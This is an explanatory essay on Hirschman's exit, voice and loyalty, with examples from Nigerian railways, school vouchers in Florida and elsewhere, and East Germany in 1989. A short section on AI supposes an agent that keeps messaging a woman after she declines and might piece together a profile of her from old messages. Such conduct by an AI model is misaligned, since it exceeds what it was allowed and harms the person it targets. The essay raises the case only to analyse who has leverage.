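# Exit, Voice and Loyalty: When Leaving or Protesting Makes Firms, States and AI Systems Respond

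## How leaving and complaining correct an organization

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* is a 1970 book by the economist Albert O. Hirschman about how people respond when a firm, organization or state that serves them gets worse. Hirschman argued that they can correct it either by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining and pressing for change, which he called voice. His third term, loyalty, is the attachment that affects which they choose. Social scientists have since applied these terms to trade unions, schools, marriages, political parties and emigration. The terms also fit the companies that sell AI systems and, less easily, the systems themselves.

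Exit means ceasing to buy from, work for, belong to or live under an organization. Voice means any attempt to change an objectionable state of affairs rather than escape it. Hirschman deliberately defined voice broadly, so it includes a complaint at the counter, an appeal over a manager's head, a lawsuit, or a street protest meant to stir up the public. Loyalty, in his sense, is an attachment that delays exit and can encourage voice. Some later models use the same word for staying and keeping quiet, which need not involve any attachment.

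Economists had mostly studied exit and political scientists voice, and Hirschman wanted each discipline to pay attention to what the other studied. In a follow-up article with the same title as his book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1974) saw Charles Tiebout's 1956 paper on local government as a perfect expression of the economists' bias. Tiebout treated each municipality as a firm with its own package of services, and residents could show what they wanted only by moving to another one. His model left out voting and any other effort to improve the town where one already lived.

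### Repairable lapses

Hirschman began with the observation that an organization's product can get worse because its managers grow careless or comfortable, even when nothing in the technology or the market requires it. Economists of his day worried little about such a firm, since a better-run competitor would take its customers. Hirschman thought it wasteful to let a firm fail when its managers could still fix the problem, because it still had its staff, buildings and know-how. And some organizations, such as a national railway, a town's schools or a government, have no competitor to replace them.

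To fix a problem, managers must know about it and have a reason to care. That reason comes from dependence, the degree to which the organization needs something the dissatisfied group can withhold, such as money, labour, taxes, votes or permission. Exit or voice succeeds when it produces responsiveness, which requires managers to change their conduct and not only apologize.

### How exit works

Exit corrects a firm by reducing its revenue. If quality falls while the price stays the same, some customers take their business elsewhere, revenue drops, and the managers look for the cause and fix it. The customers who leave don't need to intend this result. A price rise also drives some buyers away, but the firm earns more from each one who stays, so it may come out ahead. When quality slips through carelessness, the firm loses revenue with every departing customer and has no savings to offset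 it.

Hirschman used the term "management's reaction function" for the link between the revenue a firm loses and how its managers respond. He supposed that exit repairs a firm only when the loss is moderate. If revenue falls only a little, managers do nothing because they don't notice or they put it down to chance. A moderate loss alarms them but leaves the firm with the means to recover, so they restore quality. A very large loss bankrupts the firm before any remedy can take effect.

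Hirschman thought a firm does best with a mixture of alert and inert customers. If every customer watched quality closely, the firm would have no time to recover from a mistake. Alert customers warn the firm by leaving promptly. Others do not notice the decline or do not bother to leave, and the money they keep paying gives the firm time to fix the problem.

Suppose a company has 1,000 customers who each pay $10 a month, so it takes in $10,000 a month. Running costs are $6,000 a month. The service develops a fault that would cost another $1,000 a month for half a year to repair, and the company has no savings. Sales normally vary by a few per cent, so managers ignore a loss of less than 5 per cent, or 50 customers. To cover running costs and the repair, they need $7,000 a month, or 700 customers. Here *a* is 5 per cent and *b* is 30 per cent.

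If nearly all the customers are inert and only 20 leave, revenue is $9,800, the managers notice nothing unusual, and 980 people keep paying for a faulty service. If nearly all are alert and 900 leave at once, revenue falls to $1,000 and the company closes with a fault it could have repaired. If 350 leave, the company declines more slowly, but the remaining $6,500 covers its running costs and not the repair, so the fault persists and more customers leave. If 150 are alert and 850 are inert, revenue falls to $8,500. The managers notice the drop and use the $2,500 left after running costs to pay for the repair.

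Although it doesn't matter who the 150 are in this example, it matters a great deal who leaves when the first to go are also the people who would have complained most effectively. Hirschman thought this had happened on Nigeria's railways and in American public schools.

Competition can also hide customers' dissatisfaction completely. If three such companies have the same fault and 150 customers of each move to the next, every company gains as many customers as it loses. Revenue stays at $10,000, and no manager learns that anyone is unhappy. Hirschman discusses this in the book under the heading "Competition as collusive behavior", though the firms need not have agreed on anything. Their customers keep switching in search of something better that none of the firms sells, and they might have done more good by staying and complaining.

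### How voice works

Voice takes more work than exit. Dissatisfied customers have to find out whom to address, write letters, attend meetings and sometimes pay a lawyer, and few will bother unless they have some chance of influencing the outcome. A single buyer of a cheap product has almost no influence. A large buyer has more, and so do many small buyers who organize. In the book, Hirschman therefore assumed that voice takes time and money and that exit takes almost none of either. He expected voice mainly from buyers of expensive, durable goods and from members of organizations they meant to stay in.

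Each person also has a reason to leave complaining to others, because if complaints improve a service, everyone benefits, including those who never complained. Hirschman wrote in the 1974 article that what looks like apathy is often considerable interest combined with the expectation that someone else will do the work.

Voice, however, gives managers far more information than exit does. Managers who see revenue fall by $1,500 a month know that something is wrong, but not what. Ten letters describing the fault would show them where to look. Hirschman thought this mattered most where producers do not yet know how to do the job, as in day care for small children. Parents have trouble judging its quality, clear standards do not exist, and the people who run the centres are still learning what good care consists of. Besides protecting consumers, somebody has to educate the producers, and a parent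 who silently withdraws a child teaches them very little.

Complaining well is also a skill. People have to learn whom to press, how to organize and which threats work, and they keep inventing new methods. Where leaving is easy, people are less willing to complain and may never learn to do it well, and Hirschman warned that the skill of using voice declines as a result. Yet he also held that voice is more effective when people can leave, because managers have more to fear from a complainant who could go. He gave no formula for weighing these two effects, and later writers have disagreed about the balance.

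Some evidence suggests that people speak up more where they cannot easily move. In 1966, the political scientists Orbell and Uno asked residents of Columbus, Ohio, about problems in their neighbourhoods and what they planned to do about them. Black residents were more likely to plan to speak up than white residents of similar status in similar areas. Hirschman attributed this to housing segregation, which left Black families fewer places to go. The survey recorded only what people planned to do, so it does not show whether city hall responded.

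Hirschman made a stronger claim about political parties. Members far from the political centre have no other party to turn to, so the usual economic model of elections implies that their party can ignore them and court centrist voters. Hirschman argued that these members still have power because, unable to leave, they put all their energy into voice. He saw signs of this in the Republicans' nomination of Barry Goldwater in 1964 and the Democrats' nomination of George McGovern in 1972, but two nominations are weak evidence for a general rule. In later game-theoretic models of citizens and governments, voice has no effect unless it is backed by a threat to leave. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a reflection on how political scientists have used the book, objects that these models omit the stage at which people organize. When nobody can escape a bad policy alone, more people have reason to act together,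 so citizens may gain power when leaving is hard as well as when it is easy, though for different reasons. The objection seems right but incomplete, because a group that has organized still needs something the government would mind losing, and in a democracy that is often its votes.

Hirschman also came to doubt that voice is always a burden. The surge of protest in 1970, after the American invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University, changed his mind. In the 1974 article, which the *Milbank Memorial Fund Quarterly* reprinted in 1980, he argued that people who strive for a public aim already enjoy part of what they are striving for, and that taking part in a movement is the next best thing to its success. Uncertainty strengthens the effect, because nobody knows how many protesters it takes to stop a policy, and someone who cares about the outcome may want at least to be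 certain of having joined in. On such occasions people seek out effort that they would normally leave to others.

He therefore predicted that people would stop buying a food that tasted worse or avoid an unattractive car, but would protest if the food endangered health or the car was unsafe. He thought the behavior of shareholders supported this. The old Wall Street rule was that an investor who disliked the management should sell. But when Campaign G.M. raised matters of public concern at General Motors in 1970 and 1971, large universities that held shares generally kept them and took a more active part in shareholder meetings. *The Ethical Investor*, a book that grew out of discussions at Yale, recommended selling only after other attempts to correct a serious wrong had failed.

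Hirschman also corrected his account of exit, which he had too readily assumed was easy. If a manufacturer leaves a supplier after spending months teaching it to make a special part, it has to spend months teaching the next supplier, and the first supplier loses what it invested in the relationship. Both therefore have good reason to talk before they part, even if neither feels any loyalty.

Hirschman, drawing on the political scientist Stein Rokkan, wrote that every organization needs a minimum of both exit and voice as feedback but cannot survive unlimited amounts of either. Too much exit dissolves the organization, and too much voice disrupts it until it can no longer function.

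### Loyalty and the threat to leave

A person who can leave easily and finds complaining a chore has little reason to stay and argue. Some people do it anyway, and in chapter 7 of the book Hirschman explained this by loyalty, which as a rule holds back exit and prompts voice. A loyal member stays past the point where an indifferent one would leave, and once she has decided to stay, she has more reason to look for a way to be heard.

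Hirschman regarded loyalty as more than sentiment, because the loyal member usually expects that she or someone else can turn the organization round. He found that expectation even in the saying "our country, right or wrong", which would make no sense if the country were certain to always do wrong. Without any hope of influence, staying is closer to blind faith. He compared loyalty to a protective tariff, a barrier of limited height that gives a struggling producer time to recover. Loyalty looks least rational when a rival club or party is almost identical, but that is also when it is most useful, because members would otherwise switch at the first disappointment and none would remain to press for improvement.

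A loyal member's strongest tool is the threat to leave. People with no attachment have little use for it because they simply leave, and people who cannot leave have no such threat to make. The threat works only if it is credible, meaning that the member would rather leave than stay and be ignored. Unlimited loyalty makes it useless, because managers have no need to bargain with a member they know will never leave. Suppose that the 150 alert customers in the example are attached to the company and write before they cancel, giving it one month to fix the problem. The managers then learn what the fault is, and that $1,500 a month depends on repairing it, while the money is still coming in.

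Hirschman placed the boycott on the border between exit and voice because participants leave temporarily and promise to return if the organization changes. He also noticed that some organizations punish leaving with expulsion from a community, loss of livelihood or worse. These penalties keep members in but can also silence them, because a member who fears punishment for leaving will also be afraid to mention leaving.

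### Two choices instead of one

Barry (1974) objected in *Review Article* that Hirschman had merged two separate decisions. A dissatisfied person chooses whether to leave or stay and whether to speak or keep quiet, which makes four possible responses.

| | Keeps quiet | Speaks up |
|---|---|---|
| **Stays** | Puts up with the decline | Complains from inside |
| **Leaves** | Goes without a word | Goes and says why |

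Hirschman contrasted people who leave silently with people who stay and complain. Barry added people who stay silently and people who complain as they leave. He was plainly right to do so, and *Exit and voice* (Hirschman, 2008), a dictionary entry on the theory, describes leaving and complaining as not mutually exclusive. People who complain as they leave give managers both a financial loss and an explanation for it. People who stay silently give managers neither, and from outside they look content. Some of the 850 customers in the example who neither left nor complained may be happy with the service and others resigned to it, but managers could not use sales figures or complaints to tell which.

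People who don't complain to management may still complain to each other. The Argentine political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell distinguished vertical voice, which people address to those in charge, from horizontal voice, in which they grumble and compare notes among themselves. Hirschman used this distinction in the dictionary entry to partly answer critics who thought free-riding would stifle voice. Talking to neighbours takes almost no effort and has to happen before any organized protest, and managers often notice a sour mood before anybody files a complaint.

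Barry was harsher about loyalty, which he called an "ad hoc equation-filler". If the only evidence that people are loyal is that they stayed and complained when they could have left, then loyalty renames their behavior without explaining it. Measuring attachment separately would solve this problem. Keith Dowding and Peter John attempted something similar in a five-year panel study of British citizens and their public services that treated loyalty as a form of social investment and distinguished private complaints from collective action. Simmons, in *Book review*, credited them with the first thorough empirical study of Hirschman's ideas, about four decades after his book appeared.

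### Three relations to an AI system

The people in Hirschman's examples mostly buy from the organization, belong to it or live under it. AI systems also affect people who do none of these things, so a person's relationship to the system matters.

A vendor is the company that develops or sells an AI system. A customer who pays for a chatbot can cancel, so she is in much the same position as one of the 1,000 customers in the example. Hirschman's remarks on day care arguably apply to her as well, since vendors are still finding out what people want from chatbots and learn little when a customer cancels without saying why.

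A deployer is a person or body that puts an AI system to use, such as a benefits agency that uses one to decide claims. The claimant pays the vendor nothing and cannot take her claim to a rival agency, so she can exit only by giving up the benefit. But the agency owes her a decision, and she may be able to appeal it or go to court.

An affected outsider is someone who is affected by an AI system's actions but is not the vendor's customer, does not deploy or use the system, and has no case before an agency that owes her an answer. An example is a woman whose photograph a stranger uploads to an image generator. She has no subscription to cancel, so her objection does not reduce the vendor's revenue, and she may not know whom to write to.

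People who object can also differ in whether they want to change the company's conduct or the system's goals. The company's conduct includes what it charges, whom it sells to, which models it keeps available and what safeguards it builds in. The system's goals are what the deployed system acts to bring about, as distinct from the company's own aims. This distinction arises with AI agents, which are systems that take a series of actions, such as sending messages or changing files, towards a task that someone gave them. It hardly arises with an ordinary product such as a car, which is not trying to achieve anything.

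An AI agent assigned to arrange an interview might keep writing to a stranger after she has declined. She can complain to the vendor, which may add a safeguard to the next version. She can also reply to the agent and try to make it stop now. The vendor depends on its customers for money, but the agent may not need her to complete its task. If it does need her agreement, she can put pressure on it by refusing. If it can reach its goal another way, such as by piecing together a profile of her from old messages, refusing gives her no leverage. She then has to rely on those with some power over the vendor or the deployer, namely customers, the courts or the government.

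## Nigerian railways and public schools: when the best complainers leave first

Hirschman's book began with a puzzle about Nigeria's state-owned railway, which kept losing peanut freight to trucks in the 1960s. The peanuts were grown in the north, some 800 miles from the ports of Lagos and Port Harcourt, and trains should have had the advantage in carrying such a bulky crop that far. Hirschman had studied the railway for an earlier book on development projects, and he could point to local reasons why truckers did well. He found it harder to explain why the railway's managers did not correct even their most obvious failings as a competitor took their freight year after year.

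In chapter 4 he concluded that the trucks had made it easier for the managers to do nothing. Exit normally gets a manager's attention by reducing revenue, and the railway did lose revenue when shippers switched, but its managers expected the national treasury to cover the loss. They had more to fear from angry shippers who depended on the trains and would have made trouble for the government until the service improved. But with trucks available, the shippers whom bad service hurt most, and who would have complained loudest, were the first to switch. The country could live with a bad railway for years because trucks carried its peanuts to the coast.

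Hirschman's interpretation was that exit failed because losing money did not put pressure on the managers, and that voice failed because the customers best at complaining had already left. He did not test this. He had no count of complaints from before and after the trucks arrived, and no similar railway without truck competition for comparison. Shippers with no alternative might have forced the managers to reform, or they might have put up with late trains.

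Hirschman thought the same thing happened in American public schools. When a town's public schools get worse, the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools. Losing pupils may prompt the school district to improve a little, but the district also loses the parents who would have come to meetings, run for the school board and kept pressing for improvement. Hirschman judged this the greater loss. He was arguing against the economist Milton Friedman, who had proposed in 1955 that governments give parents vouchers, public money to spend at a school of their choice. Friedman wanted parents to show what they thought of a school by withdrawing their children, and he complained that most of them could act only through "cumbrous political channels". Hirschman answered that democratic politics consists of using those channels and slowly improving them.

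### Why the most demanding customers leave first

When a price rises, the first buyers to leave are those who barely thought the product worth buying. Their exit does little harm to voice, since they had the least at stake. Hirschman argued that a fall in quality often drives away different people, because it acts like a price rise that is larger for customers who care more about quality.

Suppose two parents, Ana and Ben, send their children to the same free public school. A better private school nearby charges $8,000 a year, and a worse public school across town is free. The table shows how much each parent values the differences in quality.

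| Value in dollars a year | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of the private school over the local school | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Advantage of the local school over the one across town | 4,800 | 800 |
| Loss if the local school declines | 3,600 | 600 |

At first both children stay at the local school, because neither parent thinks the private school is worth $8,000 more. When the local school declines, the private school's advantage rises to $9,600 for Ana, so she pays the fee and leaves. For Ben it rises to only $1,600, so he stays, and he still prefers the local school to the one across town.

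Suppose instead that the local school keeps its quality but starts charging $1,000 a year. Ben leaves, because moving his child across town saves him $1,000 and he values the drop in quality at only $800. Ana, who left when the local school's quality declined, stays this time and pays the charge, because the private school would now cost her $7,000 more than the local one and its advantage is still worth only $6,000 to her.

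Hirschman used the term "connoisseur goods" for products that lose their keenest customers first when quality falls. These customers leave first only if there is an alternative that is both better and more expensive. If Ana could choose only between the local school and the one across town, she would stay after the decline and have a $3,600 loss to complain about. Hirschman saw the same pattern in city neighbourhoods, where the residents who most value safety and clean streets are the first to move to a more expensive suburb.

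If Ana's private school declines in turn, she may find nothing better to move to, so she will stay and fight for it. Voice is therefore strongest where quality is already high, and Hirschman expected the gap between the best services and the rest to widen. He thought this danger was greatest in societies where people can easily rise socially, because the ablest critics of poor services keep leaving them for better ones.

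The dollar figures reflect both how much a parent cares and how much she can spend, which the argument tends to conflate. Ben may care about his child's education as much as Ana does but put a low figure on it because he has little money. Parents who care about quality are also not necessarily good at complaining, and Hirschman's argument requires that the parents who leave be the ones a school board would have listened to. That is likely where they have more education, money and spare time than the parents who stay, but it is an assumption about the town that does not follow from the arithmetic.

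### The lazy monopoly

In chapter 5, Hirschman described a monopolist whose managers want a quiet life more than profit. A small competitor suits them because it takes the customers who make trouble, whereas economists usually expect even a little competition to restrain a monopolist from exploiting its customers. Hirschman's examples included power companies in developing countries, whose most demanding customers respond to blackouts by buying their own generators. Another was the United States Post Office, whose richest and most impatient customers could use the telephone or telegraph when the mail was slow. He called this "an exploitation of the poor by the lazy", because the remaining customers get poor service and nobody bothers the managers.

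An organization may therefore serve people better when nobody can leave than when a few can. Hirschman set two conditions for this. The most alert customers must be leaving without their exit repairing the organization, and voice must be able to repair it once they have to stay. The railway clearly met the first condition, but nobody knows whether it met the second.

A government can change the first condition without closing off the alternative. If the Nigerian treasury had refused to cover the railway's losses, its managers would have lost revenue they needed whenever a shipper left, and competition from trucks might have pushed them to improve the service, as economists expect. Hirschman's case against a little exit is therefore strongest where someone else makes up the revenue lost when customers leave. How strong it is for American public schools depends on how the state funds them.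 Parents who pay private school fees still pay school taxes, but in many places a district's funding depends on how many pupils it has.

### What happened to public schools in Florida

Hirschman argues that people complain less when they can leave, and that the service gets worse as a result. These claims need separate evidence, because a school that receives fewer complaints might still improve for fear of losing pupils, while another might receive as many as ever and ignore them. Researchers on school choice have mostly measured test scores and pupils' behavior, so their work provides evidence about quality but little about complaint.

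The most detailed American evidence comes from Florida. In 2001, the state announced tax credits for companies that donate to scholarship funds, which help children from low-income families pay for private school. The programme gave 15,585 scholarships worth up to $3,500 each in 2002–03, its first year, and 108,098 worth up to $7,208 each in 2017–18. *Effects of Maturing Private School Choice Programs on Public School Students* (Figlio, Hart and Karbownik, 2023) examines how this growth affected the children who stayed in public schools, using the records of about 1.2 million Florida-born children in grades 3 to 8, roughly ages 8 to 14.

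A simple comparison of public schools with many and few private competitors would mislead, because private schools may open where public schools are bad. The researchers therefore measured the competition around each public school as it stood in 2000, before the state announced the programme. They assigned each child the competition facing the school she attended in first grade, so that later moves could not distort the result. Then they compared each child with herself over time, and asked whether results improved more at the schools with above-median competition as the number of scholarships grew. In simplified form, they estimated:

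result = β × (log of scholarships that year) × (1 if competition was above the median, 0 if not) + the child's own usual level + the average for that grade and year

The coefficient β measures the extra improvement at schools with more to lose. When the programme grew by 10 per cent, combined maths and reading scores at those schools rose by an extra 0.5 per cent of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. The extra gain was about 0.7 per cent of a standard deviation in reading and about 0.3 per cent in maths. Suspensions fell by 0.9 per cent of their average rate and absences by 0.6 per cent.

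These are small numbers for a small change, but the programme grew a great deal. By 2013–14, children at the more exposed schools had gained roughly 14 per cent of a standard deviation over the others, enough to move a child from the middle of the class to about the 56th percentile. Figlio and colleagues put the effect of doubling the programme at 5.1 per cent of a standard deviation, though on their logarithmic scale a doubling strictly comes to about 3.5 per cent. The estimate fell by about 30 per cent when they allowed trends to differ across regions of the state, but it stayed positive in every version they reported.

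They then looked for other explanations. Before the announcement, scores at the two groups of schools had not been diverging in a way that could explain the later gains, although the researchers had only three earlier years to check. Public schools' average scores might also have risen because harder-to-teach children left. But when the researchers used birth records to predict each school's scores from its pupils' family background alone, the predictions barely changed. Classes at the more exposed schools got slightly smaller, enough to account for about 14 per cent of the gain. Small changes in teachers' experience and ethnicity did not appear to explain it. That left competitive pressure as the most plausible cause.

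The result counts against Hirschman's prediction for American schools but fits his general theory better, because Florida did not meet his first condition. A district there loses state money it needs for each pupil who leaves on a scholarship. Competition across the whole district also mattered more than competition near the school for every outcome except absences. This suggests that much of the response came from district officials, who control budgets and teachers' pay.

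The programme also offered exit to different parents from the ones Hirschman worried about. With a scholarship of $7,208, the private school in the example would cost Ben $792, less than the $1,000 he thinks its advantage is worth, so he leaves even before the local school declines. Ana earns too much to qualify, so she stays. Florida paid for poorer families to leave, while better-off parents stayed, along with whatever influence they had. Children from families too well off for a scholarship also gained, though less than poorer children.

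This does not prove that the schools kept their best complainers. The poor parents who filled in the scholarship forms may have been the most determined, which birth certificates cannot show. If the schools did lose such parents, the effect was too small to cancel the average gain.

Averages can also hide schools that did badly. For each near-tripling of the programme, the share of more exposed schools earning an A from the state rose by about 2.4 percentage points relative to other schools, but the share earning a D or F also rose, by about 2.1 points. The second change is large, since only 9 per cent of schools had a D or F on average. Unlike the comparisons of the same child over time, these grades partly reflect which children remained. Some of the failing schools may have declined in the way Hirschman described. To find out, a researcher would have to know which parents left and whether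 they had been complaining.

The Florida result fits earlier American studies, which Figlio and colleagues summarize as finding small gains in public school scores soon after voucher programmes began. *School Choice or School Spending*, an Education Next article that argues for school choice, describes the effects slightly more cautiously, as null to positive. Public schools also compete with charter schools, which receive public money but operate outside the ordinary district system. The estimated effects of charter expansion are similar to or smaller than the Florida figure for a doubled programme. Studies of Chile and Sweden cover schemes with a larger share of all pupils, but they mostly measure the combined effect on public and private pupils, so they cannot separate out the effect on children who stayed in public schools. Chile's private schools could also choose their pupils, which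 Florida's generally could not. Where private schools can choose, a public school may lose the pupils who are easiest to teach as well as its most vocal parents.

### Vouchers for everyone

Newer programmes come closer to the situation Hirschman feared, because they have no income limit. Arizona removed all its eligibility limits in 2022. *As School Choice Goes Universal, What New Research Is Showing* (Stone and Peetz Stephens, 2026) reports that by January 2026, 18 states had made nearly all pupils eligible for public money towards private or home schooling. *Directional Signals*, an analysis by the Georgetown University think tank FutureEd, estimated that about half of all American pupils would have access to such a programme by the 2026–27 school year.

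A universal voucher of $7,000 would reduce Ana's private school fee to $1,000. She values the private school's advantage at $6,000, so she would leave a perfectly good public school. Ben would also pay $1,000, but he values the advantage at only $1,000, so he would be indifferent between the two schools. If public schools rely on parents like Ana to complain, a universal programme should weaken those schools more than Florida's early scholarships did.

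So far, however, most of the money has gone to families who had already left public schools. Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, found that about 70 per cent of the newly eligible pupils in Arizona's programme were in private school before the state paid for it. About 18 per cent, almost 12,000 children, had switched from public schools, which enrol about 1.1 million. Participants were more likely than the average pupil to live in wealthier, whiter and higher-achieving districts. That fits Hirschman's account of who leaves, but public schools lost only roughly 1 per cent of their pupils, and so little revenue and few critics.

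Douglas Harris and Gabriel Olivier of Tulane University found a similarly modest change across eight states that had adopted universal or nearly universal programmes. Private enrolment rose only 3 to 4 per cent more than in states without them, and the programmes raised private tuition by an estimated 5 to 10 per cent. The tuition rise matters more to Ben than to Ana, because an extra few hundred dollars is enough to keep him where he is. Harris expects the effects on enrolment to grow as private schools expand and families get used to the idea.

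None of these figures shows whether public schools got better or worse. *The Impact of Universal School Vouchers on Educational Performance and Capital Expenditure*, a project still in progress, aims to measure this and notes that few researchers have examined universal programmes. Many of the new laws do not require private pupils to take state tests, so private schools are hard to judge. Public school pupils still take them, so researchers could repeat the Florida study elsewhere once enough families have moved. Until then, the Florida gains are weak evidence about universal vouchers, because the parents leaving under universal programmes are a different group from those in the Florida study.

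### Whether people complain less when they can leave

*Testing Hirschman's exit, voice, and loyalty model* (2021) directly tests his claim about complaint with a survey experiment about family doctors in the United Kingdom. Patients there register with a general practitioner, or GP, and pay nothing for a visit. The government pays each practice partly according to its number of patients, so a practice has some reason to keep them. Respondents considered a scenario in which a practice's service had declined. The researchers randomly assigned them to have no other GP to choose from, one other, or four others.

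The researchers tested two predictions from Hirschman's book. The first is that people complain most when they have no alternative and less with each additional one. The second is that people with no alternative keep quiet because they expect a monopolist to ignore them, that one alternative encourages them to complain, and that further alternatives encourage them to leave instead. The experiment supported neither, because the number of alternatives had no detectable effect on whether people said they would complain, regardless of their loyalty, which the researchers measured partly by how long patients had been with their GP.

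The experiment tests cause and effect better than an ordinary survey because it assigned alternatives at random. But it measured what people said they would do about an imaginary decline, and complaining in a questionnaire takes no effort. It also varied only whether people could leave, whereas Hirschman's railway lost its critics because they actually left. Even if all the parents at a school are equally ready to complain, the school receives fewer complaints after Ana has gone. The experiment therefore casts doubt on the idea that being able to leave makes people less willing to complain, but it doesn't test whether voice weakens when the people who complain leave.

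In a second stage, the researchers told some respondents, chosen at random, that the practice had acknowledged the decline and promised to do better. These respondents were more satisfied and less inclined to leave than those who heard nothing, and the effect was stronger among loyal patients. A practice that intends to improve can therefore benefit from saying so, but one that doesn't can use the same promise to keep its patients, since the promise worked in the experiment before the service had changed.

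It may also matter whether a complaint is individual or collective, a distinction Dowding and John made in their panel study. Ana may get her daughter a different teacher by complaining on her own, but she needs other parents to join her in a campaign over the school's budget. If she leaves the school, she therefore weakens the campaign more than the remaining parents' individual complaints. Dowding and John questioned the same people repeatedly, so they could follow changes that a single survey would miss, but they could not randomly assign who had a choice of provider. The researchers who ran the GP experiment cite the panel results as part of the evidence that users of public services do not react to decline as economic models of the market predict.

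Some evidence from Nigeria comes closer to Hirschman's original case. *Neighbourhood effects and household responses to water supply problems in Nigerian cities* (Acey, 2008) analysed interviews with 389 heads of household in ten neighbourhoods of Lagos and Benin City. Public water supply in Lagos met only about 40 per cent of demand in 2003, and the municipal system in Benin City was the main source for about 30 per cent of the city. Households that wanted more water drilled boreholes, bought from neighbours who had one, or bought small plastic bags of water at about 2,000 times the price of tap water. These households resemble the electricity customers who bought generators. Their leaving did not lead to a good public supply, though power cuts, old pipes and lack of money would have held the water agencies back anyway.

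Neighbourhoods with more renters and more migrants to the city tended to rely more on exit and less on voice. These results were preliminary, and Acey had not yet controlled for other differences between the neighbourhoods. They may also reflect how long residents expected to stay, rather than whether they had other sources of water. A tenant who expects to move in a year has little reason to campaign for a new water main, even if the tap is her only source.

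Exit from a public water system can lower its quality even if complaints stay the same. In Lagos, contaminants from hand-dug wells have spread into the piped supply, so households that left the public system for wells have made its water worse for those who still drink it.

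## East Germany in 1989: when mass departure set off protest

East Germany, officially the German Democratic Republic, was a communist state of about 16 million people that lasted from 1949 to 1990. West Germany, which was richer and democratic, treated East Germans as its own citizens, so anyone who got across the border could settle there at once. For decades these departures seemed to help limit protest in East Germany, much as trucks had drawn away the Nigerian railway's angriest customers. In 1989, tens of thousands of people fled through Hungary, many of those who stayed began to march, and within two months the government had lost control.

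### Emigration as a safety valve

In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, Hirschman (1978) explained why governments had often been glad to see people leave. In the nineteenth century, European states let millions emigrate to America, including many socialists, anarchists and reformers who might have made trouble at home. He cited a study of Italy in the decade before the First World War, which found that the socialist vote was lower where emigration was higher. Many of the same states were extending the right to vote, and he suggested that they may have found this safer because so many discontented people had left.

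The French statesman Turgot had instead expected the threat of emigration to improve governments, much as the threat of losing customers improves firms. He wrote in 1778 that America's offer of asylum would oblige European governments to be "just and enlightened". Hirschman found one government that had behaved roughly this way, Ireland's. In the late 1950s about 15 of every 1,000 Irish residents emigrated each year, mostly to Britain, and people who had once called emigration a safety valve began to compare it to haemophilia. In 1958 the Irish parties accepted a national plan to develop the economy and keep people at home. Emigration fell in the 1960s, though Hirschman left open whether this was because of the plan or because Britain had fewer jobs to offer.

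Like Ireland, East Germany depended on people who were leaving. In its early years it lost about 250,000 people a year to West Germany, many of them young and well educated. The Irish government tried to give people a reason to stay, but the East German government built the Berlin Wall in August 1961 to stop them from leaving. A firm that loses customers has to win them back or do without them. A state can also keep its citizens in by force, so its dependence on them does not guarantee that it will treat them better.

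Between 25,000 and 40,000 people a year still left East Germany after the Wall was built, at first mainly pensioners and people who were sick or disabled. Others could apply for an exit visa, at the risk of losing their jobs or university places. Few people would take that risk lightly, so the applications gave the secret police a list of discontented citizens. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* examined more than 500 randomly chosen application files and found that officials were significantly more likely to let applicants go if they had actively opposed the government. So East German officials were deliberately using emigration to relieve opposition at home.

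The policy rewarded opposition with permission to leave, so people who hoped to emigrate learned to make a nuisance of themselves. In 1984, after West Germany had attached conditions to two large loans, the East German government let about 74,000 people go, more than twice the usual number. An internal government report estimated that every exit it permitted produced one or two new applicants. The number of people involved in illegal border crossing attempts rose from about 5,000 a year before that wave to more than 13,000 afterwards, and it rose most in counties that had lost many people in 1984. Letting people leave was therefore already failing to relieve pressure some years before 1989, although most of the new pressure came from people who wanted to leave the country rather than change it.

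### The autumn of 1989

In May 1989 Hungary, a communist country where many East Germans spent their holidays, began to take down the fence on its border with Austria. On 11 September it let East Germans cross freely, and more than 10,000 did so within days. Thousands more climbed into the grounds of the West German embassy in Prague. The East German government agreed to let them go, but insisted that their trains pass through East Germany. In early October people tried to board the trains at Dresden's main station, and crowds fought the police there.

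Protest grew over the same weeks, especially in Leipzig, where people had been meeting on Mondays to pray for peace at St Nicholas Church. The crowd figures below are estimates from the time, which vary widely, and all the numbers are rounded.

| Month in 1989 | Moved to West Germany | Marched in Leipzig |
|---|---|---|
| August | 21,000 | No Monday march |
| September | 33,000 | At least 5,000 on the 25th |
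| October | 57,000 | 70,000 on the 9th, 120,000 on the 16th, up to 300,000 on the 23rd |
| November | 133,000 | Several hundred thousand on the 6th |

On 9 October the government had armed police and soldiers ready in Leipzig, but they held back. Erich Honecker, who had led the country since 1971, resigned on 18 October, and the Wall opened on 9 November. By the end of the year about 344,000 people, or 2 per cent of the population, had moved west. East Germans voted in a free election the following March, and East Germany ceased to exist in October 1990.

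The Wilson Quarterly's *Before the Fall* traces the marches to a protest movement that had begun years earlier with no hope of toppling the government, and notes that the revolution started in Leipzig, Dresden and Plauen, not in Berlin. The flight through Hungary might explain why this small movement suddenly became enormous, but it cannot explain how the movement began.

### How departures encouraged protest

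Hirschman had described exit and voice mainly as alternatives, so that more of one meant less of the other. Detlef Pollack, a sociologist in Leipzig who watched the marches firsthand, pointed out that the protests contradicted this part of the theory. Hirschman accepted the point in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993) and re-examined the events to explain how private flight and public protest had come to reinforce each other.

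One reason is that visible departures gave people information about their neighbours. In a police state people hide their opinions, so someone who is unhappy may believe that she is almost alone. When thousands of ordinary families abandon their homes and jobs, she learns that many others are unhappy too. She also learns that the government cannot stop them, so defying it looks less dangerous.

Suppose a town has 1,000 adults. Ten will march whatever happens, another 100 will march if they expect at least 50 people on the street, and another 400 will march if they expect at least 100. The other 490 will stay home. As long as people see only ten marchers, nobody else joins. Then 60 of the 490 leave for the West, and when the group of 100 hear about it, they expect at least 50 people to turn out. The next Monday 110 people march. The group of 400 now expect at least 100 marchers, so a week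 later the crowd is 510, although nobody in the town has become unhappier.

The result changes if 20 of the 60 emigrants come from the 110 people who were most ready to march. Only 90 people turn out the next Monday, the 400 stay at home, and the protest stalls. The same number of departures can start a mass protest or prevent one, depending on who leaves.

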